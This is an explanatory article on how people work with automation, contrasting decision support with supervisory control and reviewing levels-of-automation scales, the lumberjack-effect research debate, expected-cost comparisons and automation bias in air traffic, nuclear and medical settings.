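# Decision support and supervisory control: how people work with automation, and when they can take over

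## What decision support and supervisory control are

Decision support and supervisory control are the two main ways people work with automated systems. In decision support, the machine provides information or recommendations, and a person decides and acts. In supervisory control, the machine carries out the task, while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. A radiologist uses decision support when reading a scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot. An engineer exercises supervisory control in a chemical plant where automatic controllers hold temperatures and pressures steady, as does a programmer who gives a software agent a job and watches it edit the files. In both cases the person is the operator, meaning whoever uses, watches or is responsible for the machine while it runs.

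With decision support, the operator judges a recommendation before any action is taken. In supervisory control, the operator has to notice when something already under way is going wrong and change it while there is still time.

### One conflict between aircraft, handled two ways

Two airliners are cruising at the same height on converging paths, and software predicts that they will pass too close to each other in eight minutes.

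Under decision support, the software marks the two aircraft on the controller's screen and proposes turning the first one ten degrees to the left. The controller checks the other traffic nearby, may decide that it would be better for the second aircraft to climb, and radios the pilot. If the controller does nothing, the two aircraft keep flying towards each other.

Under supervisory control, the controller will have put the software in charge of these flights earlier in the shift. The software selects the turn, sends it to the aircraft over a data link and checks on radar that the aircraft is turning. The controller watches, and the aircraft turns unless the controller cancels the turn or takes the flight back.

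The quickest way to tell decision support from supervisory control is to check what happens when the person does nothing. This works better than asking whether a human is "involved", because a human is involved in both.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, is developing software of this sort for its control centre at Maastricht, where current tools only detect conflicts. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the new system will show controllers the conflict-free solutions, propose the best one and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry out solutions by itself. It was still in development in May 2026, when EUROCONTROL (2026) was looking for a programmer for its interface.

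Both decision support and supervisory control are subject to two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to respond to a real problem, and a false alarm is a response to a problem that does not exist. Both people and software can make these errors. Software that overlooks a converging pair of aircraft has missed it, and so has a controller who sees the warning and dismisses it. The consequences of an error depend on the mode. Suppose the software generates a turn for an aircraft that would have passed safely. With decision support, the controller can reject the turn, which takes only a little attention. Under supervisory control, the software turns the aircraft unless the controller intervenes.

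The controller needs situation awareness to catch such errors. This means noticing what matters now, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In this case, the controller must see both aircraft, understand that their paths converge, and anticipate that a left turn would bring the first aircraft close to a third. Operators who only monitor tend to lose some of this awareness.

### Where supervisory control comes from

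*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces supervisory control to a 1967 article by William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan on controlling a distant robot. The robot needed only enough autonomy to reach some goals by itself, while a person set the intermediate goals.

A robot arm in Sheridan's laboratory at MIT later did this with a nut and a bolt. The operator stored a routine in which the arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread and the arm repeated the turn. Otherwise the routine ended and control returned to the operator, who could also interrupt at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

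The name "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with office life. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, compares the machine to a staff. The boss gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report the results in summary. In the report's strict definition, people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors and actuators. That is, the computer measures, acts, measures the effect and corrects, without waiting for anyone. A broader definition also includes computers that only condense data for a display or expand a command into detailed steps. This covers much of decision support, so only the strict definition distinguishes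 supervisory control from decision support.

The supervisor's work runs in a cycle of five roles, which for the air traffic controller might look like this:

- **Plan:** decide what the machine should do and when to shut it down. The controller decides that the software may handle high overflights tonight, but nothing near the thunderstorms.
- **Teach:** give the machine those instructions.
- **Monitor:** watch it carry them out and make small adjustments, such as a wider margin between aircraft.
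- **Intervene:** break into the automatic operation to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
- **Learn:** draw on the experience to plan better next time.

The cycle contains loops of different lengths. Operators make adjustments within moments while monitoring, take longer to return from an intervention to giving new instructions, and take longest to apply lessons to the plan. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate, sixth function. This seems sensible, since an operator can watch a display faithfully and still not realise that it shows a failure.

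Sheridan and Hennessy count small adjustments as monitoring. It is more convenient to define intervention broadly, as any act by which the operator changes what a running machine does, from adjusting a limit to stopping it. Their simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button while the door is closing automatically. A takeover is the strongest kind of intervention, in which the operator does the task instead of the machine. The attendant has intervened without taking over, because the motor still moves the door. The same is true of a controller who cancels the software's turn, but a controller who takes back both flights and separates them by radio has taken over.

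Sheridan's paper also compares supervisory control with decision support, which it calls a "decision aid". A decision aid answers questions and gives advice while the operator still acts on the process directly, whereas in supervisory control a computer stands between the operator and the process. Early decision aids helped with medical diagnosis, geological prospecting and the configuration of computer systems, and Sheridan states explicitly that these were not supervisory control. In the office analogy, the decision aid is the research staff and the controlling computer is the production staff. Abbink and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that decision support helps only with the perception half of the perception-action cycle and does not close the cycle by itself.

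### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers wanted a finer division than these two modes. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, supplied the ten-level scale that most later work starts from. The table condenses a version of the scale for decisions and control actions, printed in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). The definitions of decision support and supervisory control show which mode most of the levels belong to, though the scale itself does not sort them this way.

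| Level | What the computer does | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person takes every decision and action | Manual work |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Decision support |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Decision support |
| 4 | Suggests one | Decision support |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Mixed: the person decides, the machine acts |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Mixed, closer to supervisory control |
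| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Supervisory control |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Supervisory control |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Supervision in name only |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Neither |

The steps between levels are not equal. Going from level 3 to level 4 only shortens a list of options, whereas going from 5 to 6 means the system no longer waits for the operator's approval and acts unless the operator objects. The council called the levels qualitative and relative. It also noted that carrying out advice needs a separate scale. A controller who accepts a suggested instruction can speak it to the pilot or send it over the data link with a single keypress. Both are the controller's decision, but with the keypress the controller has much less to do between reading the suggestion and executing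 it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, extended this by dividing any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A machine can do a lot of one function and little of another. For the two airliners, radar gathers the information, path prediction analyses it, a person or a machine chooses the turn, and a voice or a data link delivers it. An alert that only flags the conflict automates the first two functions. Proposing a turn also automates part of the third, and sending it automatically adds the fourth. The degree of automation is how much of the whole task the machine does without the person.

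Decision support can therefore be highly automated in the first two functions, as long as the operator makes the final choice and carries out the action. Supervisory control requires automation in all four. Automating the early functions can still influence the operator's choice, however. The National Research Council lists filtering among these functions, as when a display greys out aircraft that the software classes as irrelevant. The display makes no recommendation, but the controller will probably choose among the aircraft that remain bright.

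Current planning for European air traffic uses its own, shorter scale, set out in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*. At levels 1 and 2, the controller decides with the help of computed options and "has the final say". At level 3, the controller picks which aircraft the automation will guide, and can override it. At level 4, the system runs autonomously under human supervision, and suggests a return to a lower level when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. Supervisory control thus begins at level 3. The roadmap projects that Europe will operate at level 0 in 2030, at level 2 by 2035, and at level 4 in certain phases of flight by 2045.

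### Cases that fit neither definition cleanly

At level 6, the machine acts unless the operator vetoes. The software announces that it will turn the aircraft and starts a countdown. Formally the controller still decides, since silence counts as consent, but in practice this depends on how long the countdown is and what else the controller has to do. The arrangement is close to decision support if the controller has five minutes and a quiet sector, but the machine effectively decides if the controller has ten seconds and twenty aircraft on the screen.

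Collision-avoidance advice in the cockpit is mixed in the opposite way. Airliners carry equipment that works independently of the controller on the ground, and when another aircraft comes dangerously close, a synthetic voice tells the pilot to climb or descend. The pilot flies the manoeuvre, so this is nominally decision support. But airlines train pilots to comply at once, even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite, because the units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who chooses a different manoeuvre may fly into the other crew's escape path. In effect, the equipment selects the action and the pilot carries it out. A single ladder of ten levels has no good place for this combination, but the four functions describe it easily, as high automation in the first three and none in the fourth.

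Some US Air Force fighters have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control from the pilot when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit terrain. This reverses the usual roles, since the person performs the task while the machine monitors and takes over. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) credits the system with saving several lives, but adds that it may increase the risk of complacency, which means pilots checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants.

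A single installation can also use both modes at once. In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) described how this happens in plants where an accident could be serious. Some faults there develop too fast, or threaten too much, for designers to leave them to people, so the designers build in automatic protection such as a safety shutdown. The operators keep the plant running within the limits that the protection sets. Rasmussen and Goodstein doubted that this division of labour stays clear-cut, because designers are seldom fully confident in their protection and so tell the operators to check that it works and to step in if it does not. The operators then supervise the protection too, and need to know why the designers built it as they did, or they may override it by mistake.

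Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted decision support that would help operators diagnose a disturbance without recommending a response. The computer would check the sensor readings against each other and against the plant's mass and energy balances, work out where the disturbance was, and display the finding as a neutral fact. The operators would set the priorities, partly because they know about current maintenance work that the designer could not foresee. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought stored advice was a poor substitute, likely to be trivial in frequent situations and wrong in rare ones.

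The Maastricht project plans to use different modes for different kinds of traffic. Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, sets two aims in a 2023 presentation, *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*: support for deciding and executing in complex situations, and fully automated separation in basic ones. Hendrickx contrasts this with gradually transferring more and more functions in all traffic, which would inevitably include a period when machines make most decisions and operators monitor them. Maastricht chose its approach to avoid that period.

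### Disputes over the vocabulary

The levels have had critics for more than twenty years. In the National Academies report's summary, critics argue that the scales lack a scientific grounding, fix the division of work in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The critics it names include the US Defense Science Board and Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*.

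The most interesting of these charges concerns interchangeability. Automating part of a job creates new work for the person, but a ladder of levels suggests that a task is a fixed amount of work and that the person simply stops doing whatever the machine takes on. When software takes responsibility for separating aircraft, for example, the controller must check the software and anticipate its next move. Parasuraman and colleagues would probably have agreed, since the abstract of their paper states that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it.

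David Kaber and Mica Endsley, two researchers who have built and tested such scales, answered the critics separately in 2018. The National Academies report draws four points from them:

1. Levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning, by showing how people and machines can share control of a function.
2. They offer a systematic way to find out what automation does to people's awareness, workload and performance.
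3. They can change while a system runs, so nothing about them is fixed.
4. Designers have to make these choices anyway.

The report considers the criticisms refuted, which is too generous. The third point does refute the complaint about fixed division. The second point comes closest to answering the complaint about interchangeability, because a researcher who measures how a level changes the operator's awareness is not assuming that the operator stays the same. But this answer depends on having the measurements, and Jamieson and Skraaning, in a response to Kaber, doubt that enough of them exist. They cite a 1985 review of methods for dividing work between people and machines, which found that the methods presupposed large amounts of data on human performance, calibrated to the specific conditions of each new design. Another complaint that Kaber takes up, according to EE World's *Researchers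 challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, is that a level does not identify who is responsible for the outcome. This complaint is correct, since a controller at level 5 and one at level 7 might both answer for the same collision. The levels remain a good way to state who decides and who acts, but there is much less support for using them to predict whether a design will work.

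Regulators and vendors use the phrase "human in the loop" as an assurance of safety. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase confuses two meanings of "loop". In a control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions to actuators that change what the sensors measure next. Keeping a friend "in the loop" means keeping them informed, and normally calls for no action. Sheridan's remote robots had a real control loop, and a person could be part of it. Most systems that help an official or a doctor decide have no such loop, because their information comes from many sources and the decision does not routinely feed back to them. Wilson and colleagues think the metaphor hides what matters, which is what the person can see, when the person can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. They use "humanwashing" to mean using such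 language to make a system look better than it is.

They are right about one-off decisions such as a loan application, but not about all decision support. When a controller accepts a proposed turn, the aircraft changes course, the radar shows the new course and the software uses it to compute the next proposal. This is a loop just as much as a robot's is. Whether there is a loop depends more on the task than on the mode. The related expression "out of the loop" is still worth keeping. It describes an operator who has lost track of a process because a machine runs it, and Wilson and colleagues themselves read the early research on this state as being mainly about lost information.

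## Choosing the mode for each task

Few designers choose between decision support and supervisory control once for a whole system. A control room or a software project contains many tasks, and the same machine may do one of them better than any person and another one badly. It makes more sense to choose task by task, roughly in this order:

1. Split the task into its four functions, from gathering information to acting, and consider each one separately.
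2. Estimate the time budget, meaning the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which action still helps. Compare it with the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act.
3. Measure how often the person and the machine each miss real problems and raise false alarms, using the kind of cases that the task will really contain.
4. Put a cost on each kind of error, taking into account whether anyone can undo it.
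5. Write down what the person knows that the machine does not.

Splitting works for a single task, such as separating two aircraft, but is difficult for a whole shift in a complex plant. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined six nuclear power scenarios from a 1998 experiment. A team of experts had classified the scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning counted how many controllers, interlocks and automatic programs were active in each scenario, and for how long. They could justify almost any classification by choosing a different index.

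The time available can determine the mode before anyone measures an error rate. The controller with two converging airliners has eight minutes, which is enough to read a proposal, check the other traffic and speak to a pilot. An attack on a computer network can do its damage much faster, and the National Academies name cybersecurity as a field where the machine may have to act by itself for lack of time. Asking for a person's approval there only adds delay. People can still decide before an attack what the machine may disconnect, and afterwards reconnect whatever it cut off by mistake. Designers should compare the time available with the response time of an operator who is busy with something else. If the operator would have to take over from the machine, that response time should include finding out what the machine has been doing.

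A single job can call for more than one mode, because some of its actions are easier to reverse than others. When a software agent edits files under version control, a programmer can undo its mistakes in seconds, so there is little reason to approve each edit in advance. But nobody can recall an email the agent has sent to a customer. The programmer could reasonably supervise the editing but let the agent only draft emails.

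A person's knowledge is a reason to choose decision support only if it is hard to pass on to the automation. Rasmussen and Goodstein described plant operators who knew about current maintenance work, but an operator can enter a list of closed valves at the start of a shift. A doctor may have gathered from a long conversation that a patient would rather live with a risk than have another operation. That is much harder to enter, which is a good reason for the doctor and the patient to keep choosing the treatment themselves.

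### The expected cost of each arrangement

Error rates and costs fit into one formula. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing a person and a machine by expected value, which is the average outcome over many cases. If correct decisions cost nothing, their criterion comes down to this:

expected cost = p × miss rate × miss cost + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × false-alarm cost

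Here p is the probability that a given case contains a real problem. The miss rate is the share of real problems that get no response or get one too late. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that get a response. The full criterion also counts the benefits of correct decisions. Since p and the costs stay the same whoever does the job, the options differ only in their error rates.

Suppose a plant checks its pumps every night for bearings that are about to fail. Missing a failing bearing costs 1,000, and stopping a healthy pump for inspection costs 10. The plant can have an engineer judge the vibration readings without help, let the software stop pumps by itself, or have the software propose stops for the engineer to confirm or reject. The figures in the table are imaginary, and the last three columns give the expected cost of one check.

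| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 20% | 2% | **0.40** | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Software alone | 5% | 10% | 1.05 | 1.25 | **1.49** |
| Engineer vets the software's alarms | 14.5% | 3% | 0.44 | **1.02** | 1.75 |

With the software alone at p = 1%, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.50 from misses plus 0.99 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.99 from false alarms, for a total of 1.49.

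The software catches the most failing bearings, but it is the most expensive option when only one pump in a thousand is failing, because nearly all of its cost comes from stopping healthy pumps. The engineer alone is cheapest when p is below about 0.18%, vetting is cheapest between that and about 0.73%, and the software alone is cheapest above that. If old pumps fail more often than new ones, the plant could have good reason to use all three arrangements at once.

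Designers rarely know p well, and in this example a tenfold error in it reverses the answer. They should run the calculation with the highest and lowest values they consider plausible for both p and the costs. If a miss costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, both thresholds fall about tenfold, and the software should stop pumps by itself even when fewer than one in a thousand is failing.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A company that could not survive one large loss has reason to use a different criterion, because expected value counts one loss of 1,000,000 the same as a thousand losses of 1,000. The formula also leaves out the engineer's wages and whatever else the engineer could have done with the time.

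### Why a pair has its own error rates

The vetting row of the table cannot be calculated from the two rows above it. The software flags 95% of failing bearings and the engineer working alone recognises 80%, so multiplying these rates would suggest that the pair catches 76% and misses 24%. Likewise, the engineer would be expected to confirm 2% of the software's false alarms, leaving a false-alarm rate of 0.2%.

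With those rates, the calculated cost of vetting would be 0.26 at p = 0.1%, which would make it look like the best choice, but its true cost is higher than that of the engineer alone. At p = 0.5%, the calculated cost would be 1.22, which would make vetting look slightly worse than the engineer alone, but it is actually the best of the three. The multiplication gives the wrong result because the engineer behaves differently when the software has flagged a pump. In the example, the engineer rejects only 10% of the true alarms but confirms 30% of the false ones. An alarm makes people look harder, which helps them recognise a real fault but also makes a healthy pump seem suspicious. Automation bias, which is following a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, would raise the 30% figure further.

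The person and the machine may also make the same mistakes. Suppose the engineer and the software both check every pump, and either can stop it. If the software misses 5% of failing bearings, the engineer misses 20%, and their errors are independent, both miss 5% × 20% = 1%. But they read the same vibration sensor, and a badly mounted sensor can hide a fault from both. If the engineer misses every failing bearing that the software misses, the pair misses 5%, the same as the software alone.

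*Systems with Human Monitors*, an analysis based on signal detection theory, models a person and an automatic monitor watching noisy, partly correlated channels. In the model, the pair's performance depends heavily on how the person's monitoring strategy interacts with the machine's alarm threshold. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine alone the best balance of detections and false alarms, but this setting does not give the best performance for the pair. If a careful person checks every alarm, the machine can raise more of them, but if the person has started to ignore alarms, extra ones do harm.

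Automation also changes the mix of cases people handle. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes how it leaves fewer operators with greater responsibility for more difficult final decisions. If software clears the easy bags, an error rate measured on all bags will be too low for those that remain.

Designers also cannot assume that people will use a machine's output sensibly. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people tend to disregard an imperfect aid even when its advice might help them. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* that people may intervene more often than necessary when the automation is far more capable than they are. They cite a laboratory experiment in which participants working with such automation felt that they contributed too little.

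The remedy for these problems is to measure how well the person and machine perform together on realistic cases. The benchmarking study shows one way to do this. Participants did a yes-or-no detection task with and without an aid that gave its judgement and an estimate of how certain it was. The researchers then compared the results with models of pairs that ranged from combining their information perfectly to wasting most of it. Designers can use this comparison to see whether a disappointing pair needs a better machine or a better way of working together.

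### More automation, worse recovery

All of these rates apply only while the machine is working. If it breaks down, the person has to do the whole task, and may do it worse than someone who never had the machine. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder: a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails.

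Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation. A condition ranked higher if the machine did more of one function, or if it also took on a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. They then ranked the same conditions by result, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

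Onnasch and colleagues then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from +1, when every increase in automation goes with a better result, to −1, when every increase goes with a worse one. In an experiment with three degrees of automation, tau is 1 if each step up brings a significant improvement and 0.82 if only the step to the highest degree does. They averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero.

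| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The most consistent finding was that routine performance improved with more automation. Only one experiment showed the opposite, and three showed no relationship. When the automation failed and operators had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation performed worse in five of the nine experiments. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. More automation did not reliably bring the expected drop in workload, which fell in six experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

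Onnasch and colleagues then found that the trade-off becomes severe when automation goes from analysing a situation to choosing an action. Six experiments compared automation that only helped people understand a situation with automation that also selected an action. Across these experiments, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers argue that people who choose actions themselves maintain the awareness they will need if the automation fails. They recommend that operators stay involved in choosing and acting wherever recovery is a serious concern. They also reject the popular advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which automation has no drawbacks.

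The boundary falls within decision support, not between decision support and supervisory control. A display that shows a controller two converging aircraft is on one side, and a display that also proposes a turn is on the other, even though the controller still decides. The National Academies give similar advice, based on a wider body of research. They expect AI that improves people's understanding of events to be the most useful kind and the least likely to leave them out of the loop. They expect AI that carries out a whole function, from gathering data to acting, to leave people furthest out of the loop.

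There is less evidence for the boundary than a figure of −0.90 suggests. Judging by the scores that Onnasch and colleagues report for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The averages also don't measure the size of the decline. A tau of −0.34 means that the decline appeared fairly often, but the delay could be one second or one minute. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students.

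A designer needs to know the size of the trade-off, because choosing a mode is another calculation of expected cost. Letting the machine act by itself might save 2 units on every routine case compared with letting it advise, but add 500 units to the cost of each case in which it fails. The change would then lower the expected cost only if the machine failed in fewer than about one case in 250.

Those two figures are linked. The National Academies describe an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. Improving the machine makes failures rarer, but probably makes each one more serious. The person's own error rates can also change over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews emerging evidence that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight requires,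 including the ability to spot abnormalities, and adds that people who start out with AI agents may never acquire those skills. The engineer who missed 20% of failing bearings before the software arrived may miss considerably more after two years of confirming its proposals.

### Does the trade-off hold in real control rooms?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have argued for years that results from simple tasks do not carry over to complex plants. In their response to Kaber, they adopt the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones. Such systems behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts, so Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to study the systems themselves and draw design principles from what they observe.

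*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of the lumberjack effect in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. Contrary to the predicted decline, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

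Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns the loss or error of the automation itself. The failure in the experiment was a fault in the plant, a valve that did not close, and the procedure system kept working throughout. A fair test would have switched the procedure system off or made it suggest a wrong step. A working system that helps crews manage faults might well help them more at a higher degree of automation.

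Their other objections concern measurement. The awareness questionnaire tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, but someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference in how they handled the fault. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and recovery. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted pattern, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted them too quickly.

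The 2018 slides evidently cover the same experiment, and their figures strengthen this last objection. The rise in awareness only just reached the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05). The statistical evidence was considerably stronger for the operators' ratings, which showed more difficulty and poorer cooperation with the system as automation increased. But Jamieson and Skraaning had reasonable answers to some of the criticism. The questionnaire had picked up differences between scenarios, so it was measuring something, and experiments with very similar methods in the same laboratory had found the effects their designers expected.

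In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. Their later paper, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argues that researchers have never properly settled what counts as an automation failure, and uses three aviation safety events to show that a narrow definition leaves out too much. This is a fair point. If software handles a reading from a broken sensor exactly as its designers intended, the narrow definition may not count that as a software failure, but the crew still has to deal with the result.

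Wickens and colleagues are right about the experiment, though. It is good evidence that more automated procedures need not make crews worse at handling plant faults, which the procedures are designed for. It provides very little evidence about what crews would do if the procedure system itself failed, so a designer who cites it to show that operators can safely lose their automation is misusing it.

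The remaining evidence from professionals is inconclusive. The slides list six experiments with working operators or military personnel in realistic settings, including two that Jamieson and Skraaning had reanalysed. None of the experiments that measured performance after a failure found it worse with more automation. That is suggestive, but Onnasch and colleagues count one of the six, with airline pilots, as support for the trade-off, although they score only its routine performance in their table. One of the reanalysed experiments, from 2002, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming the response to failures. However, most of its participants were engineers, although the slides later list them as licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

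Jamieson and Skraaning also looked for operators out of the loop in a 2009 experiment, in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and the crew helped when something failed. After screening the performance data, they and their experts classed 17 events as probably out of the loop and 127 as in the loop. They concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur. The study was exploratory and also varied staffing, displays and other things, so it is weak evidence either way.

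A newer laboratory study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), partly supports the trade-off. In it, 204 students worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation. For half of them, the software highlighted all aircraft on converging paths at the same height, including pairs that would pass safely, and left the rest to the student. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, the software missed six of the 30 conflicts, and the student had to notice and intervene.

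The students whose software normally acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that it overlooked, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. The students with highlighting, however, intervened more often for aircraft that would have passed safely. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or the detection of conflicts while the software was working, so the experiment shows a disadvantage of automation but not its benefits. The software also overlooked a fifth of all conflicts, far more than a control centre would accept, and people may react quite differently to the first failure in five years.

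Whether a 12-second delay matters depends on the time budget. It matters little to a controller who has eight minutes. In this simulation, each aircraft had a line on the screen showing where it would be in 20 seconds, and for a pair that close together, a 12-second delay would use up most of the time left. A designer who has accepted the lumberjack effect therefore still has to consider the time budget when choosing a mode. Slower recovery may be acceptable in return for better routine work when there is plenty of time, but when time is short, the designer has to keep the person involved in every choice or provide a fallback, which is an action the machine takes by itself to reach a safe state if nobody takes over.

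A system can also change mode while it runs. The National Academies distinguish adaptive automation, where the system sets its own degree of automation, from adaptable automation, where the operator sets it. They cite a review by Gloria Calhoun, who found that the few available studies generally favour adaptable automation, with benefits for workload and performance. However, operators may be too busy to change the setting when they most need to.

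An adaptive system needs a signal that the operator is struggling, and Griffiths and colleagues tested whether people's own reports could provide one. Every three minutes they paused the simulation and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the software from 1 to 10. When a student's workload rating was one point above that student's own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next conflict that the software missed. When fatigue was one point above average, the student was 1.4 times less likely to do so. Higher trust was associated with better performance, but an earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses and found no effect of workload. Because the two experiments disagree, it is too early to let a system change the division of work based on such ratings.

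## Designing decision support so that the person still judges

Leaving the final decision to a person is worthwhile only if their judgement adds something to the machine's. An air traffic controller who accepts every turn the software proposes only adds delay. To be useful, the controller has to accept the good proposals and reject the bad ones, and the software's design can make that easier or harder. Designers choose whether to show evidence or a recommendation, whether to show it before or after the controller has judged the situation, how readily to raise an alert, and how to display uncertainty.

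### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

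The result depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better by itself. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the advice.

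Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a successor on generative AI, in which AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and finds nearly the same pattern, with g = 0.53 for human-AI pairs against people alone and g = −0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results measured the AI alone, so the −0.35 rests on much less evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall in the 2024 analysis disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that pairs were getting better. Even so, the −0.35 makes that less likely.

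A hospital may still want a doctor to decide even when the AI scores higher, because the doctor answers for the patient and knows things that are missing from the test cases. But it should not expect the doctor's approval to raise accuracy. Dividing the work between the person and the AI looks more promising. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that did this, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better on both comparisons, but the studies also differed in many other ways, so the division may not be the cause.

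### Automation bias

Some of the shortfall comes from people ignoring good advice, and some from automation bias. Automation bias includes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it.

The best-known figures on following wrong advice come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) appraises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with a suggested rating beside each one. The first ten suggestions were correct to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. When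 the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

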